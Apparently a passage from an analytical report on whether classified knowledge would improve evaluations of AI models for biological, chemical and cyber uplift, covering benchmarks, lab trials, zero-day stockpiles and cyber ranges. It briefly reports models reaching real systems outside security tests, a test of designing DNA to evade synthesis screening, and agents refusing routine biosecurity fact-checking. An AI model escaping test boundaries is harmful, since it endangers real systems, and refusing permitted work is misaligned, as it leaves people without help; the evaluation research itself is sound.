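| Biology of disease-causing organisms | Most of it, in journals and textbooks | Results that governments have classified or scientists have chosen not to publish |
| Past weapons programmes | Histories, memoirs and many declassified records | Some technical records |
| Large-scale manufacturing | General methods | Trade secrets |
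| Government experiments on how serious a threat is ("threat characterization") | The existence of some programmes | Many of the results |
| Weak points in a country's defences | General studies and audits | Assessments of particular places and systems |

Nobody outside government can measure how much knowledge about biological weapons is classified, because there is no public inventory and even a project's title may be secret. A page count wouldn't help much anyway, since one page explaining why a method fails could be more useful to an assessor than many old production reports. People who say that nearly everything important about these weapons is public may be right, but they are guessing about classified material they haven't seen.

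### Where the line has fallen

In September 2001 The New York Times disclosed three secret American biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had set up a small germ factory in Nevada with equipment anyone could buy, and made harmless bacteria there. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax to see whether the American vaccine worked against it. Officials called the projects defensive and therefore legal under the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but some arms control specialists disagreed.

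Two of the projects began with something public, since Russian scientists had described the anthrax strain in a journal and the factory's parts were on sale. The government kept secret whether the strain and the factory worked. The Nevada project is especially relevant to AI because it was in effect a test of what a small group could do unaided, which is the second step of a misuse assessment. But a defence agency can hire more skilled people than most terrorists can, so the result is probably a poor guide to what novices would manage. The case also shows why estimates of the classified share are so weak, because outsiders had no way to count these projects until the newspaper reported on them.

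Ten years later, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government had funded the work and not classified it. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Officials then tried and failed to find a way to give the full papers only to scientists who needed them, and the journals published them.

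In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind. It backed publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full within a few months, though the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before publication.

The board had also received a classified briefing before it voted. One member, Michael Osterholm, later complained that the briefing was incomplete and of little use. This is one person's view of one briefing, but public comments on what secret information added to a decision about biology are rare.

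The government can also restrict information it has already published. In early 2002 it began withdrawing more than 6,600 old technical reports, mostly about making biological and chemical weapons. Withdrawing a report doesn't remove the copies people already have, so whether a fact is officially restricted is a poor guide to whether a model could have learned it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

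Ordinary specialists supplied the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, without help from a security agency. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, to get a question right, a person or model has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. The experts who provided the human comparison had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

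The experts' average score was only 22.1%, which sounds worse than it is. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, with independent errors:

chance of getting the whole question right = 0.74⁵ ≈ 22%

Someone guessing at random would get such a question right about 3% of the time (1 in 32). By the same arithmetic, a score of 58% corresponds to being right about 90% of the time on each statement, and a score of 22% corresponds to about 74%. The gap is therefore smaller for single statements than for whole questions.

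Classified data probably would not have improved this answer key much. The questions are about routine problems in a virology laboratory, which university virologists understand better than most intelligence officers do. But an agency that knew which of these problems had delayed a real weapons programme might have chosen different questions.

The test's makers also kept it confidential without classifying it, using precautions that a company can take without security clearances. The novice study used six sets of written questions, only two of which were fully public. Some participants found questions from those public sets online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the two early. The colleagues who ran the sessions did not have the answers to the private sets.

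### Trials at the bench

The novices in that study worked at a computer. With language models, they outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

Working in a laboratory is harder. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial run by Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a common kind of research procedure that takes three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

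Three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The final chemical analysis found the product for three people in the o1 group and two in the internet group.

These numbers are far too small to show whether o1 helped. If it made no difference and four of the ten people were going to finish on their first try regardless, chance alone would put at least three of those four in the o1 group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, and the researchers concluded that the task had been too easy to separate the groups well. They learned more from watching people work. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could process images and sound, repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

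Los Alamos has staff with security clearances, and one of the researchers works in its national security offices. The team could presumably have based the trial on secret weapons data, but they chose a harmless textbook procedure and published the results. Secret data might have pointed them to a more revealing task, but it would not have solved their main problem, which was having only ten participants.

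The research organisation Active Site ran the trial by Hong and colleagues in Massachusetts, with 153 participants. They came for 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The developers had turned off the models' safety filters. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that doctors use to carry genes into patients, so nobody learned to make anything dangerous.

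Few people in either group completed the core sequence, but the more detailed results favour the models somewhat. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group reached the step. That group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The models seem to have helped people get further into the work without helping many more of them finish.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also did not test whether participants could set up a laboratory or buy materials, both of which a real attacker would need to do.

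The two open studies let people use models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The models helped a great deal with tasks done at a computer but made no clear difference to whether people completed tasks in the laboratory. The participants and tasks also differed, so the setting may not fully explain the contrast, but it is a good reason not to treat a high score on a question set as a measure of what someone could make.

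Active Site might have learned from classified data whether its five tasks resemble the ones that stopped people in real programmes. Its advisory board already included national security experts, who advised on the design and approved publication. But the main result came from counting how many people succeeded, which didn't require classified data.

### The newest models

Laboratory trials take months, so the evidence on current models comes mostly from question sets, planning exercises and expert opinion. Models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have largely levelled off at well over twice the expert average.

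| Who or what took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Human experts (average) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 58% |

Differences of a few points mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 went from slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 to slightly behind it.

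The GPT-5.6 Sol figure comes from the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a private biosecurity organisation. OpenAI switched off the model's biological content filters for the testing. The model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, including one on niche facts that only a handful of specialists know. SecureBio's biologists then questioned the model at length and found that it gave experts meaningful help, though it still needed human judgment. SecureBio needed access to an unfiltered model, which only OpenAI could give.

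Planning exercises also show large gains, though models made little difference in the earliest ones. Gupta and colleagues recount that RAND divided red teamers into 15 groups, some with 2023 models and some without, and found no significant difference in how viable their biological attack plans were. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that by July 2025 Anthropic was giving groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. It lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers.

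*Section 2*, another of hugobowne's summaries of Anthropic's reports, gives results from a later virology trial. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of Claude Mythos Preview. But people using Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures in their plans, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6.

Expert red teamers rate models lower than the test scores would suggest. In September 2026 Anthropic's biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet rated one of the company's models as equal to a world-leading expert. The reviewers found that some dose and yield figures were guesses, and that some plans were too optimistic until someone challenged them. People carried the model's mistakes forward unless they knew enough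 to catch them.

Anthropic also gives model-assisted teams a beneficial problem that requires similar skills. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three were generalists, and the graders could not reliably tell their work from the specialists'. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a later exercise with the November model. Most participants thought the task would have been impossible to finish in the time without the model, yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the company's verdict on that model but wants to know what score would have changed it.

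### Which decisions are still open

Developers have already acted on this evidence. In July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent a "High" rating for biological and chemical risk, the first time it had given a product that rating, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating two GPT-5.6 models the same way. Anthropic likewise assumes that its strongest models can help people with basic training make known weapons.

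The rule from medicine gives a fairly clear answer for these decisions. The companies have already turned on the safeguards, so a classified test that confirmed the danger would not change what they do. A classified test that showed a model to be harmless might let them relax the safeguards, but it would have to be very convincing to outweigh so much open evidence to the contrary.

Relaxing safeguards would have some value, because broad ones get in the way of legitimate work. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes asking AI agents to check the facts in a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner ended up checking by hand. Agencies could help developers by telling them which subjects are less dangerous than they sound. Developers can also make exceptions for particular users. Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude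 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

It is harder to judge whether a model crosses the more demanding threshold, which is being able to substitute for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called the judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. An agency that knows what such a team lacks could plausibly change this judgment in either direction.

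Models that people can download also increase the risk. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over many kinds of harm. But anyone who has downloaded the model can retrain it to stop refusing.

### The case for secret tests

Assessors without classified information have to guess which tasks matter. They choose problems that are hard for academic biologists, who don't make weapons. State programmes spent decades making them, and government laboratories have since tried out what a terrorist might do. People who worked in those places may know that one step looks hard on paper but gives capable people no trouble, while another that textbooks barely cover stops nearly everyone. If the questions leave out a step that stops nearly everyone, assessors could clear a dangerous model.

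The Active Site trial gives this argument some support, because it shows how easily well-informed people misjudge difficulty. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants without models and 27% of those with them would complete the core sequence. The actual figures were about 7% without models and 5% with them. The researchers had also expected growing cells to be difficult, since people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half the participants without models managed it.

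If an agency did share what it knows, the resulting test would be dangerous to publish. From twenty questions about the steps where people actually fail, an attacker could learn where to concentrate, even without the answers. Published scores would also show which of those steps a model could already help with. Improving the test would therefore strengthen the case for keeping it secret. The American government evidently accepted some version of this argument, because in 2024 it planned classified tests of biological risk.

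Outsiders can't safely check some of a model's answers. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, a model has to design DNA that would get past the screening that companies use to catch dangerous orders. Anthropic plans to drop the test, partly because the automatic marking may reject designs that would work and accept ones that wouldn't. Finding out for certain would require making the DNA. Few people would want an AI company to do that, but a government laboratory might be able to, with proper containment and a defensive purpose. The laboratory's advantage would come from its facilities and legal authority as much as from any secret document.

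### Does anyone know which steps defeat people?

The argument for secret tests assumes that state programmes learned which steps are hard and recorded this knowledge in a form others can use. Two scholars who studied such programmes give reasons to doubt that assumption. Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) both argue that success depends heavily on tacit knowledge and on how people work together.

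Vogel studied the scientists who announced in 2002 that they had made poliovirus from scratch, and found that one stage depended on a preparation that experienced people in the field often got wrong, for reasons they could not fully explain. Many commentators had taken the announcement to mean that anyone with the published method could do the same. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists and found that even within the Soviet programme, teams given detailed instructions by another site could need years to get the same results.

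If they are right, teams fail at different steps depending on who is in the laboratory, what equipment they have and whether their managers let them talk to one another. A classified record of what went wrong in one Soviet plant would then be a limited guide to where a small group with an AI model would get stuck. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that secrecy held programmes back by keeping people with complementary skills apart.

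This work is also evidence that outsiders can learn a lot. Both scholars relied largely on interviews, as the researchers who studied Aum Shinrikyo did, and published what they found.

Their argument has limits. Some of the people with tacit knowledge worked in secret programmes, so the argument could support giving cleared veterans a larger role. But the United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and few of its veterans can be left to ask. Both books also appeared years before anyone could photograph a failed experiment and ask a model what had gone wrong. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still counts lack of hands-on skill as a significant barrier for non-experts, but describes the evidence from laboratory tasks as mixed. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded a picture, so better use of the same models might have helped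 more.

### A gap that secrecy does not close

Turner's review raises a different difficulty. It examines what biosecurity tests of AI models measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner has experience of the official side, having spent years working on biodefence as a US government contractor.

To get from a test score to an estimate of risk, an assessor has to estimate how many people are trying to make a biological weapon, and also know whether a user would ask the right questions, recognise a wrong answer and manage to carry out the advice. A classified test might have better questions than an open one, but an assessor who saw only the score would know just as little about the user.

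In 2008, a National Research Council committee reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism risk, which drew on classified information. The committee found serious flaws in the method and advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had fixed them.

Larger trials would do more to close the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few big laboratory studies, perhaps through a group of institutions, to find out exactly where models help. Developers could then build quick tests of those points for each new model. Agencies could suggest which tasks to include, and might be willing to if the list mixed important tasks with unimportant ones without identifying which were which.

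Developers could also publish more. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier review of model reports, which found that none of the reports met a proposed standard for describing chemical and biological tests. Companies leave out details that no law requires them to keep secret, so outsiders often can't judge even the unclassified assessments.

Classified knowledge could improve biological testing mainly by correcting the choice of tasks, and it could matter a good deal for judging how much a model helps states and other well-resourced teams. For novices and known weapons, assessors without classified knowledge have already produced enough evidence for developers to act. Classified information might overturn this conclusion, but nothing in the public record suggests that it would.

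### Chemical weapons

The same is mostly true of chemical weapons. The relevant chemistry is mostly old and published, and no law makes it secret from the moment it is created. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, publicly lists the main chemicals of concern so that industry and inspectors know what to watch. Secrets are more likely to concern newer agents, how military programmes stored and spread them, and who is trying to buy ingredients.

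There is less open evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones, however. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices doing comparable chemistry, and one would be hard to run safely. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against any exercise in which harmless ingredients could combine into something hazardous, which rules out much of chemistry. Gupta and colleagues tested chemical attack plans on paper and did not confirm a material effect.

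That leaves expert opinion, often from very few people. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third rated it zero. Reporting only the median would hide that disagreement, and three ratings are too few to explain it. The convention allows governments to make small amounts of these chemicals for protective research, so some government chemists have handled them. They could probably judge which of the three experts was right, although a dozen more outside chemists would also help.

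## Testing a model for help with cyberattacks

Assessors can let a model carry out a complete cyberattack, which they would never do with a biological or chemical weapon. They build a computer network with no outside connection, give the model a target on it and see whether the model gets in. Most of the scoring is automatic, because testers can observe whether an attempt to break into a program succeeded, whereas experts may disagree about whether a weapon design would work.

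Outsiders therefore have much less trouble marking cyber tests than nuclear ones. The agencies' secrets are more useful for choosing realistic targets, working out what an attacker could do without the model, and judging whether success on a test network would carry over to a real one.

### What the agencies hold

An agency may hold zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. It can use one against any system that runs the software until somebody else finds the flaw. An assessor can also use zero-days as an answer key when testing whether a model can find software flaws, because they cannot have appeared in any model's training data.

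Agency staff also have long experience of operations against people who are trying to keep them out. A spy service may want to stay inside a ministry's network for years, and one careless action can end the operation. Staff who have done this know what defenders notice and how often plans go wrong. A test that ends when the model gets into a network doesn't measure whether it could stay there undetected.

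Other secrets concern particular systems, such as the layout of a foreign telephone company's network or the old equipment still running a domestic power station. Agencies also watch each other, so they may know which tools a rival state already has and therefore how much a model would add.

### The 2017 leak

Outsiders got an unusual look at this kind of knowledge when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools taken from the NSA. The group began releasing the tools in August 2016 and published its most damaging collection in April 2017. The US government never formally acknowledged the tools, but journalists matched part of the code to a document leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

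One tool broke into Windows computers, and The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Other files suggested that the agency had hacked EastNets, a Dubai company that connects banks to the international payments network, though EastNets denied it. Researchers at CrySyS Lab in Budapest found code that checked a computer for signs of about 45 other hacking groups, apparently to warn NSA staff if a rival was already there. The NSA seems to have tracked some of these groups years before security companies publicly described them.

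Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaws a month before the April leak, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. Many organisations still had not installed the fix in May, when attackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea used the tool in a program called WannaCry. WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. By then the flaws were public, so the damage came from slow patching as much as from the original secret.

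The leak is good evidence that an agency held flaws, access to particular networks and knowledge of its rivals, but we can infer little from it about what agencies hold in 2026. Security researchers have also spent nine years writing about the leaked tools, and current models were presumably trained on much of that writing.

### How officials decide whether to disclose a flaw

When an American agency finds or buys a zero-day, a board drawn from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments decides whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying. The NSA runs the secretariat for this Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the White House published its rules in November 2017. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence and other operations against how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely someone else is to find the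 flaw.

The rules favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, and each year the board reviews the flaws it has withheld. Some flaws never reach the board, including those an agency received under an agreement with a foreign partner.

Outsiders can only guess how many flaws the government keeps secret. Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated in 2016 that it had a few dozen and was adding fewer than ten a year. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but the ones it kept were presumably the most useful. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had reviewed in an earlier year.

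This process also gives agencies their own reason to test AI models. If a publicly available model finds a withheld flaw, the argument for keeping it secret is much weaker, because criminals and rival states can find it the same way.

### What people can learn without a clearance

Unlike nuclear weapons design, breaking into computers is a skill people can practise openly, legally and for good pay. Companies hire specialists to attack their systems and pay strangers rewards, called bug bounties, for reporting flaws. Universities publish research on new kinds of attack, competitions give prizes for breaking into fully updated products, and a public catalogue lists known flaws. Commercial testing firms employ many people who learned the trade in intelligence agencies. Brokers have publicly offered more than $2 million for the most valuable zero-days.

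Government attack teams also publish some of what they learn. In August 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, an American civilian body, described lessons from two simulated attacks on organisations (Geller, 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*).

Published flaws are also enough for many attackers. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that a large fraction of real harm comes from public flaws that some users have not patched. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

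An assessor worried about ordinary criminals can therefore write a reasonable test from public material, and a security agency has in effect confirmed that this is the right material to use. States may use different methods, and an agency might not publish what it knows about them.

### What Anthropic reported about Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good test case for how far open methods can go. Anthropic reported that the model found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before others had similar tools.

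*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model to find a security flaw. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file. For the most common kind of flaw they studied, an automatic tool could confirm that an error was real. Another copy of the model then threw out trivial reports, and human specialists checked the most serious ones. In 89% of 198 reports they reviewed, the specialists gave exactly the same severity rating as the model.

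A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

To use a flaw in an attack, someone has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could write exploits for flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

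None of this required a security clearance, because the code was public. The zero-days also showed that the model wasn't just repeating its training data, since it can't have memorised flaws that nobody had published. But outsiders had to take much of the report on trust. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic, a private company with a large stock of zero-days, kept the details secret until the software's makers could fix them, to avoid helping attackers. It published digital fingerprints of some of its documents, which will let readers check later that it did not change them.

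### What UK AISI measured

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One uses capture-the-flag challenges, which come from security competitions and require a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of attempts on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

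Those challenges test one skill at a time, while a cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to complete many steps in sequence. The institute's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. On a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

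A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones 3 times. The two models were also close on expert-level challenges, where Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That gap is smaller than the difference between the institute's own two figures for Mythos Preview.

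The institute had also estimated the length of tasks that models could complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and the spring models exceeded that trend. They succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, so the test could no longer measure how capable they were. Only six tasks in the set took experts eight hours or more.

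UK AISI said it could not tell from the ranges whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, because they had no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off an alarm. It had good reason to ask the security agencies for help with that question, and it later did.

### What Epoch AI concluded from public evidence

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, is an outside review that used only public evidence. The research group combined about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

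Mythos Preview did much better than its rivals on two academic tests that appeared after its launch. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports its results on both. ExploitBench uses 41 old flaws in software that runs inside the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, full control of the affected program, on 21 of them, and no other model did so in the standard setup. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, it succeeded 157 times using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

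Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the practical gain was probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious.

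The Frontier Model Forum has argued that recent gains in cybersecurity follow the long-term trend and are not a sudden jump. But its example was a test of general software engineering, and Epoch AI's index is more relevant to writing exploits.

Someone with a clearance could have resolved part of Epoch AI's doubt, but so could Anthropic. The missing evidence was an ordinary controlled comparison in which older models got the same budget and the same programs. Within about two months of the launch, public evidence supported a fairly confident conclusion about exploits.

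### Newer models and a harder range

By December 2026 the strongest models were much more capable than Mythos Preview. Irregular, a commercial testing company, uses CyScenarioBench to test models on complete attacks, and it told Epoch AI that results from different developers are comparable. The two OpenAI figures here come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the rest come from Epoch AI.

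| Model | Developer | Success rate on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

Irregular also asks models to find zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges Irregular rates Easy, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, so the company's specialists evidently can't predict very well which challenges will be difficult for a model. But neither GPT-6 Astra nor its predecessor solved any challenge in the top category, Elite, so a private tester could still write tasks that the best models it tried couldn't solve.

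UK AISI spent five months building a range called Zero Energy, which follows many of the practices that defenders recommend. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route planted by its designers. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models got in without human help on every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The model's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

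The test had some weaknesses. The institute switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and a mistake in the range's settings gave the models an easier start than the institute had intended. The network was small and had automatic defences but no people responding to alarms. It also had no cloud services, which most real companies use.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its top level, if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OODA Loop reported that OpenAI at first could not rule out that its Astra model met this definition, then decided that it did. UK AISI thought the Zero Energy results supported the rating.

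It is hard to tell how much secret knowledge went into Zero Energy. The NCSC publishes a lot of advice about securing networks, and its reviewers may have used nothing else. Someone from a company that defends banks could perhaps have done the same job. Still, the agency helped a civilian tester build a better target without running the test itself, and the results are public.

### Would it work on a real network?

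Zero Energy partly answered the question that UK AISI had left open in April, but nobody was monitoring the network. To see how much monitoring could matter, suppose an attack takes 100 actions, each of which might alert the defenders, and a single alert is enough to stop it.

chance of finishing unnoticed if each action has a 1% chance of detection = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

chance of finishing unnoticed if each action has a 5% chance of detection = 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

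A model that always succeeds on an unmonitored cyber range could therefore succeed a third of the time against one organisation and almost never against another. Staff who have run long secret operations probably have a good idea of the true detection rates, but their agencies are unlikely to publish them.

The answer matters more for some attackers than for others. A state that wants to get into a specific ministry has a serious problem if its chance of success is 0.6%. A criminal who doesn't care who the victim is can try 100 organisations. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 45%, and at $168 each they would cost less than $17,000 in total. An assessor could reasonably be alarmed about criminals without knowing the detection rate.

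Outsiders can also measure some of this. Commercial testers attack monitored networks every week with the owners' permission, and they could let a model do it. UK AISI set several models to work for two weeks on a test copy of its own research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. The models found real problems, including a settings mistake that would have let attackers impersonate other users. The obstacles to more such tests are permission, cost and the risk of breaking something. Results would also vary a lot between organisations, since the two simulated attacks Geller described had very different outcomes.

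Some evidence has also come by accident. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the test. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means. These cases show that models can get into some real systems, but they are little evidence of whether models can get into well-defended ones.

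Agencies also see attacks that victims never make public. Officials warned in November that flaws were coming to light at a record rate, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). An outsider looking only at test scores might have expected that rise already. Agencies may know why it has not happened, or they may not know either. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that hostile actors will become faster and more efficient without changing their goals, which suggests that the agency expects more of the kinds of attack it already knows.

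### Does AI make the agencies' secrets less valuable?

An agency's stock of zero-days looks less special if a model can find thousands of them in a few weeks. Software makers will fix what the models find, and some of those flaws will be ones an agency was using. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND had access to more than 200 zero-days for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a given stock in a year. At that rate, most of a stock lasts a long time:

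share still secret after five years = 0.943⁵ ≈ 75%

If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, a number chosen only for illustration, hardly any would last:

share still secret after five years = 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

The true rate has probably gone up a lot. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many of those flaws an agency was holding. The curl case suggests the effect will be uneven, because software that people have already checked thoroughly may have few flaws left to find.

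People who think the agencies will keep their advantage reply that flaws are no longer scarce. A spy would have little use for most of a thousand flaws in Linux. To choose the right one, the spy has to know what software the target runs, whether the exploit will work the first time and what the defenders will notice. The NSA's Windows tool, for example, was valuable because so many targets ran Windows.

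Part of that reply already looks weak. In one ExploitBench task, Mythos Preview wrote a much more reliable exploit than the publicly known ones. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the test, had privately discussed the same approach with another specialist, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. Nothing about it was public, so the model had worked it out itself. Companies in Project Glasswing also found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide what to fix first. On Zero Energy, the models had to work out which weaknesses would get them to the target.

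The reply is stronger for facts about particular targets. A model can't work out from public code what equipment a foreign ministry has installed, although it may be able to find out once it is inside the network. An assessor should therefore expect the agencies' knowledge of flaws to lose value faster than their knowledge of networks and of other states.

### What a classified benchmark could add

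The June 2026 executive order calls for secret hacking tests. One reason to want them is that models may have seen the answers to public tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. Memorized answers could explain some of the gap, though the new flaws may also be harder.

But that version was not classified. Software makers now fix so many flaws that anyone can write a fresh test every few months, and private testers can keep their tasks off the internet.

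Secret zero-days would allow one test that is harder to do openly. When a model finds eight flaws in a program, an outsider can confirm that they are real but can't tell how many it missed. An agency that knew of twenty could see that the model had found, say, eight of those and missed twelve. Epoch AI's main difficulty in judging Mythos Preview was the lack of a good public test of how well models find flaws. Testers could get much the same information by giving a model an old version of a program and waiting to see which flaws people discover later. The agencies' test would be quicker, and they would also learn which of their secrets were no longer safe.

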